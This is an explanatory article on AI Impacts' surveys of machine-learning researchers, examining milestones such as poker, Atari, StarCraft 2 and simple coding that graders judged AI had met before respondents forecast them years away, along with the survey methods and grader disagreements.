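# AI milestones that researchers forecast years ahead after they had been reached

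## What were AI researchers asked to forecast?

In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker. Their median answer was 2027. But a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019, as the essayist Scott Alexander pointed out in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

In 2016, AI Impacts first asked researchers to forecast when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, including playing poker, and it has reused the list since. These surveys are best known for their forecasts of human-level AI, which nobody can check yet. The task forecasts are easier to check. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) noted in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that respondents expected AI to achieve many of the tasks within a decade, so events would soon show how reliable the individual experts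 were.

A milestone here is one of these tasks as the questionnaire words it. It counts as already met if a named grader judged that a system made public before the survey opened satisfied that wording. A grader is someone who looks back and decides whether and when AI managed the task.

### Who answered

The first three rounds went to people with a recent paper at a leading AI venue. In 2016, invitations went to authors from the 2015 editions of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences but went to only a random half of their authors, because AI Impacts shared the address list with another survey team. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both that round and the 2023 round, which added four venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning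 Research*).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey open | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 (working addresses) |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Tasks on the list | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Answers per task | at least 24 | roughly 90 to 100 (estimate) | about 250 |

The response rates are ordinary for a large expert survey. The 2023 team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague to limit how much strong opinions about AI's future affected who replied. When they compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The team found nothing that they thought would change the results much, but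 they checked for a link between background and opinion only in forecasts of human-level AI, not in forecasts of the tasks.

Some of the 32 tasks involve language, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur or writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. Others involve games (Go, StarCraft 2, Angry Birds and old Atari games), mathematics, music, programming, image recognition or robots that fold laundry. The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires use the same wording for all 32. In 2023 the team added seven tasks that are more ambitious, including fine-tuning an open-source language model, replicating a published machine-learning study, building a website that handles payments, and installing the electrical wiring in a new house.

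AI Impacts gave each respondent only four tasks, picked at random regardless of specialty. In 2023 this produced around 250 answers per task. Grace and colleagues give no such figure for 2022, but four tasks each for 738 people, spread over 32 tasks, comes to roughly 92 per task. The real number could be higher or lower, because some people quit before reaching the tasks, which were in the fifth of seven blocks (73% finished the survey), while those who had taken part in earlier surveys received a slightly longer questionnaire. Subtracting the answers about occupations and human-level AI from the roughly 5,000 timing answers that survived data cleaning leaves a little over 100 per task.

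### What "feasible" means

Researchers forecast when each task would be "feasible", not when somebody would have done it. In both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a task counted as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within a year if it chose to. The instructions told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

This is a looser test than "has been demonstrated". If a rich laboratory could, within eight months, build a program that beats every human at Angry Birds, the task is feasible today, before any such program is published and even if the laboratory never builds one. A milestone that has already been met is also feasible, since the people who built the system could presumably build it again, so the correct answer to "how many years until this is feasible?" is zero.

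The definition is lenient about who must have done the work and when, but the wording of each task sets the standard of performance. Some of these standards are high. One task asks for a system that sees a single labelled picture of a new object and then recognises that object in real scenes as well as a typical person would. Respondents could believe that the best laboratories are capable of almost anything and still think that the systems they knew of fell short of that standard.

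### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts asked every timing question in two forms and says that in 2016 it gave each form to half of the respondents. In 2022 and 2023, each respondent got only one of the two forms throughout the survey.

In the fixed-probabilities question, respondents estimate when a task will reach each of three given probabilities of being feasible. The wording is "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", with boxes for a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%). In 2022, someone who thought a task was fairly close might have written 2, 5 and 12, which would put the even chance at 2027.

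The fixed-years question asks how likely it is that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A comparable respondent might answer 60%, 85% and 99%. (For 2016, Grace and colleagues give the intervals as 10, 25 and 50 years in their 2017 paper.) The respondent never gives the year when the chance reaches 50%, so the analyst has to infer it. The earliest date is also a decade away, so a respondent who thinks a task has already been done and one who is sure it will be done in three years can both reasonably answer 100% for all three periods.

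The fixed-years form produced later dates in every round, although in principle the two forms sample different points on the same curve. This difference is one possible reason for the odd forecasts.

The surveys' broadest question was about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it came in the same two forms. HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without a major disruption. Everyone who got this question saw it at the start of the survey, well before the questions about tasks.

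### From many answers to one date

There are two ways to boil the answers down to a single year, and they can disagree.

The first is the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, meaning the middle one of the years that respondents gave for a 50% chance on a task. Alexander's date of 2027 for poker is one of these medians. The median is easy to understand, and a few extreme answers barely change it. But it uses only half of the respondents, so each task's median in 2022 is based on about 45 or 50 people.

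The second is the aggregate forecast, which uses both halves. Each respondent has supplied three points, every one of them a pair of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve through the three, choosing it from the gamma family, a set of lopsided curves over positive numbers with two adjustable parameters. Call the curve for respondent *i* F_i(t), the probability that this person gives to the task being feasible within *t* years. The fit picks the parameters that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. The fixed-years answer of 60%, 85% and 99% yields a curve that crosses 50% between seven and eight years out. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of everybody's curves,

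G(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N,

and its 50% date is the year in which G reaches one half.

If three people give a milestone a 50% chance of being reached within 3, 5 and 40 years, respectively, the median answer is 5 years. But if each forecast is modeled as an exponential curve, the simplest gamma distribution, the average of the three curves reaches 50% only after six or seven years, because the 40-year forecast adds almost no probability in the early years. A gamma curve also starts at zero probability on the day of the survey, so it can represent a milestone that has already been reached only as one that will be reached almost immediately.

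In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2061, while the median answer in the fixed-probabilities form was 2057. The second figure comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which notes that it is not in the paper. When Grace and colleagues report "medians" in 2017, they mean the 50% point of the averaged curve, though most readers would take the word to mean the middle respondent's answer. They averaged over the two forms because they found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which gives more accurate predictions.

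### Why the list still contained finished tasks

By 2022 the list was six years old, but Grace and colleagues included every task from 2016 in the new surveys, "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". A task's presence on the list therefore doesn't show whether they thought it had yet to be achieved.

AI Impacts kept the 2022 survey close to the 2016 one so that the results could be compared over time. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, described the 2022 round as "as similar to the 2016 one as practical" in a post that Stein-Perlman (2022) shared as *2022 AI expert survey results*. Baobao Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions for a 2019 survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives this as the reason much of the 2019 data cannot be compared directly with the 2016 results. People who had answered an earlier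 survey received their old questions again, so that AI Impacts could follow the same individuals across the years. The fixed-years question on HLMI asks about 40 years where the others ask about 50, a mistake from a previous round that the team kept for consistency. The match with 2016 is close but not exact. Alexander writes that the wording was the same, but AI Impacts mentions "a small number of changes" and promises a list of them.

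The exported 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published in full, contains no warning that some of the tasks might already be feasible. The task section opens with the question and the definition of "feasible", followed immediately by the tasks. It has no box for "already feasible" and no instruction to enter zero, or 100%, when a task is done. The only guidance in the general introduction is that many questions are uncertain and respondents should give their best guesses. Two optional comment boxes follow the last task. The export leaves out pagination and the routing that decided who saw which question, so it doesn't show exactly what each respondent saw, but any warning should appear in its text.

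The questionnaire's wording suggests that the tasks had not yet been achieved, since asking "how many years until" a task "will be feasible" presupposes that it is not feasible now. Six of the 32 tasks also have background notes with references from 2015 or 2016, which AI Impacts left unchanged. The note on recognising a new object says that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples, and the note on sorting long lists describes what several systems from 2015 could and could not do. A respondent in 2022 who assumed these notes were up to date would have had some reason to think that the organisers considered those problems unsolved. Poker and writing a simple sorting program in Python had no notes, so only the phrasing of the question could have misled anyone about those two tasks.

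Respondents could answer zero, and Alexander reports that a few did. Others who thought a task was finished may have left the boxes blank or typed a remark where the form wanted a number, and the cleaning rules would have removed most such answers. There cannot have been many, because out of 5,218 timing questions in the 2022 data, the team discarded only 79 answers as incomplete and 15 for lacking a numeric year. Others will have skipped a question, though over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Even if a tenth of the people who saw the poker question skipped it because they knew that a program had already won, counting them all as zeros would move the median only to about the 44th percentile of the recorded answers.

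## Which milestones did the 2022 survey place in the future after graders say they were met?

Alexander counts three: winning at poker, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, and writing Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, which sorts a list. AI Impacts left the tasks out of its published summary of the 2022 results, so he took the forecasts from the raw data. In summer 2022, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of achieving each task within three to five years.

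The table compares these forecasts with those from 2016. Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the same 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), and his table also gives the median 90% dates from 2016. Some dates include half-years because they come from adding a median such as 5.5 years to 2016.

| Task | Year met (Alexander) | 2016 forecast, 50% | 2016 forecast, 90% | 2022 forecast, 50% |
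|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2021.5 | 2027 |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2022.5 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | 2025 |

In May and June 2016, the median survey respondent gave poker a 90% chance of being feasible within 5.5 years, or by about the end of 2021. Roughly half a year after that date, the median respondent to the new survey thought an even chance was still five years away. The 2016 respondents were also close on grouping pictures. Their forecast for Python was too late, and the 2022 median was only one year earlier, although Alexander thinks AI had done the task in the meantime.

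The 2016 dates depend slightly on how one combines the answers. Grace and colleagues got 3.6 years for poker and 8.2 for Python from their averaged curves, while the median answers were 3 and 10 years. With either method, the forecast date for poker falls well before the 2022 survey.

Alexander reports that all three of his judges accepted Pluribus as meeting the poker task. For the other two tasks, he gives the year 2021 but reports no vote and names no system. He doesn't say who the judges were or how they settled disagreements. He calls dating these achievements "hard and subjective" and presents his dates as the best he could do.

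### Five tasks that fell soon after the survey

The judges ruled that ChatGPT met five more tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, nearly four months after the survey closed (Alexander rounds this to three), so these tasks had not yet been done when respondents answered that summer.

Alexander gives median forecasts of five, four, five, ten and nine years for the five tasks, without naming them. These figures match, in order, the five tasks he dates to 2022 in his comparison with the 2022 survey.

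| Task | 2016 forecast, 50% | 2022 forecast, 50% | Years ahead in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 5 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026.5 | 4 (4.5 by the dates) |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 5 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 10 |
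| Explain a program's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 9 |

His tables give 2023 as the date for one more task, the high-school history essay, which the 2022 survey forecast for 2025. That makes nine tasks that AI managed earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. It managed eight of them before the date by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of success.

Alexander uses the ChatGPT tasks to answer the objection that respondents may have seen a finished task on a forecasting survey and assumed they had misunderstood the question. If so, they should have done better on tasks that were unfinished but about to be achieved. They forecast four to ten years for those tasks, similar to the five they forecast for poker. The comparison is useful, but the two mistakes are different. A researcher can be forgiven for not foreseeing a product that OpenAI hadn't announced, whereas *Scientific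 American* had covered the poker result in 2019.

Under the survey's definition, a task is "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year. If the judges are right about ChatGPT, OpenAI needed only a few months, so the correct answer for those five tasks was arguably zero as well, though only people with inside knowledge could have been confident of it.

### How a grader reaches a verdict

For most of the 32 tasks, nobody has run a formal test, so a grader has to judge from the available evidence. He reads the task's full wording, looks for a system that might satisfy it, and checks whether the evidence meets that standard. If he decides that the system passes, he still has to work out when it became public.

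Levermore and Alexander disagreed about whether the speech transcription milestone had been met. It requires a machine to cope with varied accents and background noise as well as a typical person. In the discussion under Levermore's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander said he planned to grade it as unmet because he remembered the standard as the best human transcribers. Levermore pointed out the actual wording and cited Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI had compared with professional transcribers and described as close to human level. He reasoned that if Whisper roughly matches professionals, it very likely matches a typical person.

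A commenter named Lorenzo tried Whisper on some recordings. Lorenzo thought it was probably better than a typical person on clear speech with standard accents, but its transcript of a noisy recording with varied accents seemed worse, and Lorenzo would have graded the task as unmet. Lorenzo and Levermore were applying the same question wording to the same system. Lorenzo's test was closer to the conditions in the question, but it was a single sample.

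Short labels also misdescribe some tasks. Alexander's tables describe the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", while the questionnaire asked about the median employee of a clothing store. Levermore labels one task "Generate video from a photograph", although the task in the questionnaire starts from a short video. Graders can still work from the full text, and these two errors may not have affected any verdict, though Alexander's memory of the transcription task nearly did.

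### Levermore's count

As of February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had met ten tasks and not met the other 22. The ten were poker, grouping pictures, Python code, speech transcription, the five tasks that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, and producing a realistic video of a place from a substantially different angle when given a short video of it. By his estimate, the 2016 respondents had expected about nine tasks to be done by then.

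He gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number. He also says he wrote the post quickly and did not check it to his organisation's usual standard.

Levermore counts a task only if a laboratory has publicly disclosed a system that does it. He expects this rule to make his count too low, since laboratories may have unpublished systems. It also leaves out tasks that nobody has attempted. One commenter suggested that Angry Birds was probably within reach but laboratories had lost interest in it, and Levermore agreed that his rule was stricter than the survey's definition. He then considered four tasks: Angry Birds, laundry, playing Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and playing Go with only as much practice as a human. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he guessed that if the top laboratories had tried all four a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance that they would have managed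 two by then. He put little weight on this estimate, but if it is roughly right, some of his 22 unmet tasks may have been feasible in the survey's sense.

In line with the survey's definition, he also treats a system that was public by February 2023 as evidence that the task was feasible about a year earlier. If he is right, all ten tasks were feasible before the survey opened in June 2022. The median respondent put them between three and ten years away.

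Some of these ten tasks may have been met only after the survey. Levermore gives no years for his verdicts, and some of the systems he relies on, including ChatGPT, came out after it. But when he took a quick look at the 2022 data, many of the tasks he thought AI had completed before the survey still had median forecasts above zero. If his judgments were right, he wrote, the experts seemed "pretty poorly clued up on recent developments".

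### Where the graders disagreed

The two gradings ended up similar partly because the graders talked to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent gradings would be. Alexander was working on a similar project when Levermore published his post on 1 March 2023, and he questioned several of the verdicts in the comments. Levermore changed two of them within days. Alexander then said he agreed with all of Levermore's verdicts but was least sure about translation.

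Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts also took part. The table lists every task where at least one of the three objected to a verdict or where Alexander's article is inconsistent.

| Task | Positions at first | Levermore's final verdict | Alexander's article, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | Levermore: met; Alexander: unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Explain moves in computer games | Levermore: unmet; Alexander: met | Met | Met (2022) |
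| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Levermore: unmet; Alexander: met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Transcribe speech | Levermore: met; Alexander: unmet | Met | Met (2022) in one table, unmet in two |
| Write a high-school history essay | Levermore: unmet; Alexander: met | Unmet | Met (2023) |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | Levermore: met; Stein-Perlman: unmet | Met | Met (2021) |
| Learn to sort very long lists | Levermore: met; Stein-Perlman: unmet | Met | Met (2022) |
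| Produce a new view of a 3D scene | Levermore: met | Met | Met (2021) in one table, unmet in two |

Levermore's total stayed at ten after his revision because he replaced StarCraft with the task of explaining moves. He dropped StarCraft after Alexander argued that the program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions.

The evidence on explaining moves is thin. For any computer game that a machine plays well, the questionnaire asks for explanations of its moves that feel concise and complete to a layman. Alexander had played part of a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves, until it began making impossible ones. He also cited a program from Meta that had beaten people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT and found its explanations good. He then asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, for ten seconds.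 It clearly explained what Agent57 was doing and why, which left him "just about convinced". But ChatGPT was making up the play it described, so the exercise hardly tests whether it could explain a real program's choices. A stricter grader could reasonably take this task off the list of five.

Translation could as easily be added to the list. Alexander first counted it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, one of whom had taken a university module in translation, and all of them thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He also noted that at least one organisation still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, though he allowed that business might be lagging behind the technology. A few quick tests and three friends' opinions cannot settle the question, because the questionnaire asks about most types of text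 in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech and Arabic. If translation counts, ChatGPT met a sixth task that the 2022 respondents had placed years away, in 2027.

The graders ended up disagreeing only about the date for the history essay milestone. Levermore reasoned that if ChatGPT had written a whole essay that earned high marks, somebody would have publicised it. Instead, he found a high-school teacher who gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A commenter on the copy of his post on LessWrong, another forum, reported asking ChatGPT the questionnaire's example question, about the whaling industry and the Industrial Revolution. The commenter's friend, who taught history, gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16 but not a high mark.

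Alexander then pointed to essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed that they met the standard. Levermore left his verdict unchanged because, he said, the chatbot came out too late for his February cut-off. He thought it would be reasonable to include it, which would bring his total to eleven. Alexander's comparison with the 2016 survey has the same eleven tasks.

Graders who count sorting long lists as met credit different systems. Alexander's article credits ChatGPT, if the matching of forecasts to tasks above is right. Stein-Perlman strongly objected to counting language models for the sorting tasks, and accepted this one only because Levermore's evidence was a specialised sorting algorithm, tested on up to a billion numbers. Levermore said that nobody had tried to find flaws in his reasoning. If he is right and the algorithm was public before June 2022, this task had already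 been met, like poker and Python.

### Two answers in one article

In his article's table comparing results with the 2016 forecasts, Alexander dates the 3D-scene task to 2021 and speech transcription to 2022. He marks both as unmet in the article's other two tables, which cover the 2022 forecasts and how far each forecast moved between the two surveys.

His text repeats the discrepancy between the tables, so it is more than a misprint. He writes that the 2016 respondents' dates were too late for six tasks, which is correct only if the 3D scene and transcription count as met; if both are unmet, there are four. He then writes that nine tasks came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, which is correct only if both count as unmet; if both are met, there are eleven. He may have made the tables at different points in his exchange with Levermore, since he first meant to grade transcription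 as unmet, but that wouldn't explain the 3D scene, which he did not question in the discussion.

The choice changes the number of already-met tasks. If AI could produce new views of a scene in 2021, that is a fourth task the 2022 respondents placed in the future. Their median for it was 2027, later than their dates for Python and grouping pictures. Transcription would be another task met soon after the survey, since OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. Levermore counts both tasks as met, so the count of three uses the stricter of Alexander's two versions.

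The graders agree most clearly on poker. Alexander's judges were unanimous, Levermore agreed, and neither Alexander nor Stein-Perlman raised it as a doubtful case. Both graders also accept the picture-grouping task as met, but Alexander's article doesn't name a system to check. The Python task is more doubtful because it limits what the system is given, and Stein-Perlman and Levermore disagree about whether a model trained on public code, which includes examples of quicksort, satisfies it. Alexander seems to have grown more confident over a few months. In March 2023 he wrote that the 2022 list had "at least one" task that AI had clearly achieved before the survey came out, and by June he was naming three.

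## Had AI already won at poker, Atari and StarCraft?

Outsiders can best check the graders' verdicts on games, because the researchers who built the programs tested them against people and published the scores. Five tasks on the list can be checked this way: winning at poker, two tasks about old Atari games, StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds.

The verdicts depend on how strictly one reads each task. A strict reading requires evidence that the program literally met every condition. A lenient reading interprets vague words in the program's favour but still requires it to meet any condition stated explicitly in the questionnaire, such as a time limit.

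### Poker

Grace and colleagues give the full wording of the poker task as "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The World Series is a yearly festival of tournaments, and winning it usually means winning the Main Event, which thousands of players enter for $10,000 each. They play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards, everyone shares five face-up cards, and anyone may bet as much as they have. The compulsory bets, called blinds, grow as the tournament goes on, and play continues until one person has all the chips.

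About half a year after the 2016 survey closed, a program beat professionals in one-on-one poker. Fortune (2019) reports that Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four of them over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Libratus used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, as *PokerGPT* (2024) notes. In this method, a program plays against itself, starting with random actions. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, adds the difference to a running total for that action (the "regret"), and then chooses high-regret actions more often. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, and a tournament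 table has up to nine or ten.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program for six-player poker that gave up the guarantee and aimed to beat strong people in practice. Pluribus first computes a rough strategy for the whole game by self-play, treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. This took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing. During a real hand, Pluribus follows the rough strategy in the opening round of betting and then searches for a better one. It looks a limited distance ahead and assumes that each remaining player might continue in any of four styles, three of which lean towards folding, calling and raising respectively. Before acting, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

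Brown and Sandholm tested one copy of Pluribus against five professionals, drawn each day from a pool of 13, and five copies against one professional. Facebook (2019), whose AI laboratory worked on the program with Carnegie Mellon, also reported a result for Linus Loeliger that came too late for the paper.

| Opponents | Hands | Margin for Pluribus (big blinds per 100 hands) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
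| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Darren Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Chris Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets, and Brown and Sandholm call 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands a very high win rate against such players. The opponents suit the task well, since Ferguson won the Main Event in 2000 and Greg Merson, one of the 13, won it in 2012.

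The winning margins are less certain than the word "superhuman" suggests. Luck matters so much in poker that, according to Facebook, top professionals often lose money over 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm therefore used a technique that subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand, such as the value of being dealt strong cards. Even after this correction, the main result is only about two standard errors above zero. They got a p-value of 0.028 with a one-tailed test, which tests only whether Pluribus is profitable. A two-sided 95% range would run from about −0.1 to 9.7 big blinds, which just includes zero. The separate win over Elias and Ferguson combined (p = 0.014) makes a fluke much less likely. Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of the game, finished roughly even, as *SpinGPT* (2025) also points out. His result doesn't show that Pluribus is better than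 the very best player, though a program can win a tournament without being better than everyone in it.

A more serious objection is that Pluribus never played a tournament. Every player began every hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds. *Rational AI* (2021), an analysis of the published hands, also notes that the players did not directly receive what they won. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on performance. In the Main Event, players keep their winnings from hand to hand and are out when they have no chips left, and the blinds rise as play continues. A champion has to play well with hundreds of big blinds and with ten, and a strategy that Pluribus computed for 100 may not be good for ten.

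Chips are also worth something different in a tournament. Players often estimate their value with the Independent Chip Model, which converts stacks into expected prize money. Suppose three players remain with equal stacks and prizes of $50, $30 and $20, so each stack is worth $33.33. One player bets everything against another with an even chance of winning. The winner will hold two thirds of the chips, worth 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = $43.33, and the loser gets $20. The bet is worth $31.67 on average, less than the player's stack was worth before. The player needs to win about 57% of the time to break even, whereas a program that counts only chips would accept any chance above 50%.

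This difference matters less for the survey's task than for a professional's income, because the task is about winning. In the same model, a player's chance of finishing first equals his share of the chips, so trying to win as many chips as possible is roughly the right strategy for a program if only first place counts.

"Well enough to win" also can't mean "likely to win". In a field of 8,000, someone ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would still win only about once in 800 attempts, so nobody could demonstrate the skill by waiting for a victory. A victory would also prove little, since amateurs have won, including Chris Moneymaker, an accountant, in 2003. Winning over thousands of hands against a group that includes two former champions is better evidence than winning the tournament.

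There are two lesser objections. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) observes that in most hands of no-limit hold'em all but two players fold in the opening round, so it is unclear how good these programs are when everyone stays in. That is a fair reason to doubt Pluribus as a test of multi-player reasoning, but players at the World Series fold in the same way. The second is that Pluribus never adapts to its opponents, so against a weak field it would probably win more slowly than a human expert who spots and punishes mistakes. Its results held steady over the 12 days, though, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit.

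The survey's definition of "feasible" settles most of the remaining doubt, because it allows one of the richest laboratories up to a year. A laboratory would have had to compute strategies for other stack sizes and larger tables, and each extra player makes the game exponentially more complex. But Pluribus cost less than $150 to train, so Facebook could very probably have adapted it within a year.

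### Every Atari game

The broader Atari task is to "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." The questionnaire includes games like Frostbite, which require planning towards intermediate goals. In 2022, the median respondent expected AI to do this in 2027. Alexander and Levermore both mark the task as unmet, but the evidence that it had been met is better than their verdicts suggest.

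Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind (*Agent57*, 2020) built a program that outscored the standard human baseline on all 57 Atari games that researchers normally use. Earlier programs had beaten the baseline on 51 or 52. They did well on most games but learned almost nothing on a few, usually for one of two reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring at all. In Skiing, the whole score arrives at the end, so the program has trouble working out which early mistake slowed it down.

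Agent57 is a neural network that learns from the screen and the score how valuable each action is. To make it explore, its designers give it a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. The network learns 32 ways of playing at once, which differ in how much weight they give to the bonus and to points far in the future. A separate controller tracks recent scores and picks the one working best, so in Skiing it soon settles on the one that gives future points the most weight. The designers used the same settings for every game and no human demonstrations, which satisfies the condition about game-specific knowledge.

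Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 at Alien after one billion frames, less than half the human baseline, and about 253,000 after 90 billion. The amount of training doesn't count against Agent57 here, because the task's wording sets no limit on it. AI Impacts did set a limit in the other Atari task, so the omission looks deliberate.

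The doubtful phrase is "professional game testers". Researchers report results as a human-normalised score,

(program − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the baseline. The people behind the baseline had about two hours to get used to each game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what people can do. Agent57's median result is 19 times the baseline, which suggests that on many games the baseline is low. It isn't low everywhere: in Skiing the human score is 92% of the way from random play to a perfect run. Some of Agent57's victories were also narrow. At the 5th percentile of the 57 games, which is roughly the third-worst game, it scored 117% of the baseline, and the designers counted its best average during training as its final score. Slightly better testers could have kept a game or two.

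However, AI Impacts had this kind of comparison in mind. Its questionnaire cites the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, the program that made Atari a standard test, and reports that it outperformed professional game testers on 47% of games. That figure comes from the same sort of benchmark, with testers who had practised for about as long. It also helps to interpret the word "all". Nobody has tested Agent57 on most of the several hundred games for Atari's console, but the 47% is a share of the 49 games in the 2015 test, so the questionnaire was already using "Atari games" to mean the games in the researchers' benchmark.

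Alexander labels the task "Beat the best human Atari players without game-specific knowledge". He is right to mark it unmet by that standard, since Agent57's designers agree that every current program is far from optimal in some games. He gives no reason, so it isn't clear whether he graded the label or the task's full text. By the full text, AI had met the milestone by March 2020, if the 57 games count as "Atari".

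### Half of the Atari games after 20 minutes

In the other Atari task, the program has to outperform "human novices on 50% of Atari games" after only 20 minutes of play, again with no game-specific knowledge. The deep Q-network needed hundreds of hours, according to the questionnaire.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported the closest result before the survey. Its program, EfficientZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to try out sequences of moves before making one, so it learns more from each minute of real play. EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero, an earlier program from DeepMind. The most important trains the model to make its prediction of the next situation match the one that actually follows. Without this change, the program's average score fell from 194% of the human baseline to 88%. Another change lets the program predict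 the total of upcoming points without predicting exactly when each will come, and the third lets it re-evaluate old experience using its current strategy.

Ye and colleagues gave EfficientZero 400,000 frames of each game, a little under two hours of play. It beat the human baseline on 14 of 26 games, and its median score was 109% of the baseline. The best previous program had a median of 42% with the same amount of play. EfficientZero scored 414 at Breakout, where the human baseline was 30.5, but only 296 at Frostbite, where the baseline was 4,335.

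So a program could beat people on half the games in a standard test, but this is not quite the survey's task. Twenty minutes of play is about 72,000 frames, less than a fifth of what EfficientZero received, and Ye and colleagues give no result at that point. They also used 26 games, whereas Agent57 faced 57. If EfficientZero failed on all the others, it would beat people on only 25% of the 57. On the other hand, the human player it was compared with had practised for two hours and was presumably better than a "novice". It is impossible to say how far an easier opponent would make up for EfficientZero's shorter training.

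AI had not met this milestone even on a lenient reading of "novice", because the text specifies 20 minutes. It is less clear whether the milestone was feasible. Median scores with two hours of play had risen from 14% of the baseline to 109% in less than three years, so a well-funded laboratory might have met it within a year. The 2022 respondents, whose median forecast was 2027, were at worst too cautious about this task, and they had not missed a published result.

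### StarCraft 2

StarCraft 2 is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. The task is to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with the program "given a video of the screen".

DeepMind's AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program before the survey. It first learned to imitate people from recordings of their games, then played against many other versions of itself, some of which DeepMind trained only to find weaknesses in the rest. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Komincz then won a live game against a version that had to move its view around the map as a human does. Later that year, playing anonymously on the public ladder, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top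 league, with each of the game's three factions, and ranked above 99.8% of players.

Alexander told Levermore that this still left the champions to beat. On a ladder of 100,000 people, the top 0.2% is 200 people. Brown and Sandholm add in a note that AI programs for StarCraft 2 and another game, Dota 2, had beaten top humans, but that people learned to beat them with experience. They suggest this happened because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, so the programs could have weaknesses that opponents could find. AlphaStar's early wins came in a handful of games, before people had much chance to look for such weaknesses.

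AlphaStar didn't watch a video of the screen either. The game's software sent it a list of the visible units with details such as their type, position and health, while a human has to work these out from the screen. Alexander's label, "Beat the best human Starcraft players", doesn't mention the video, but he still marks the task as unmet.

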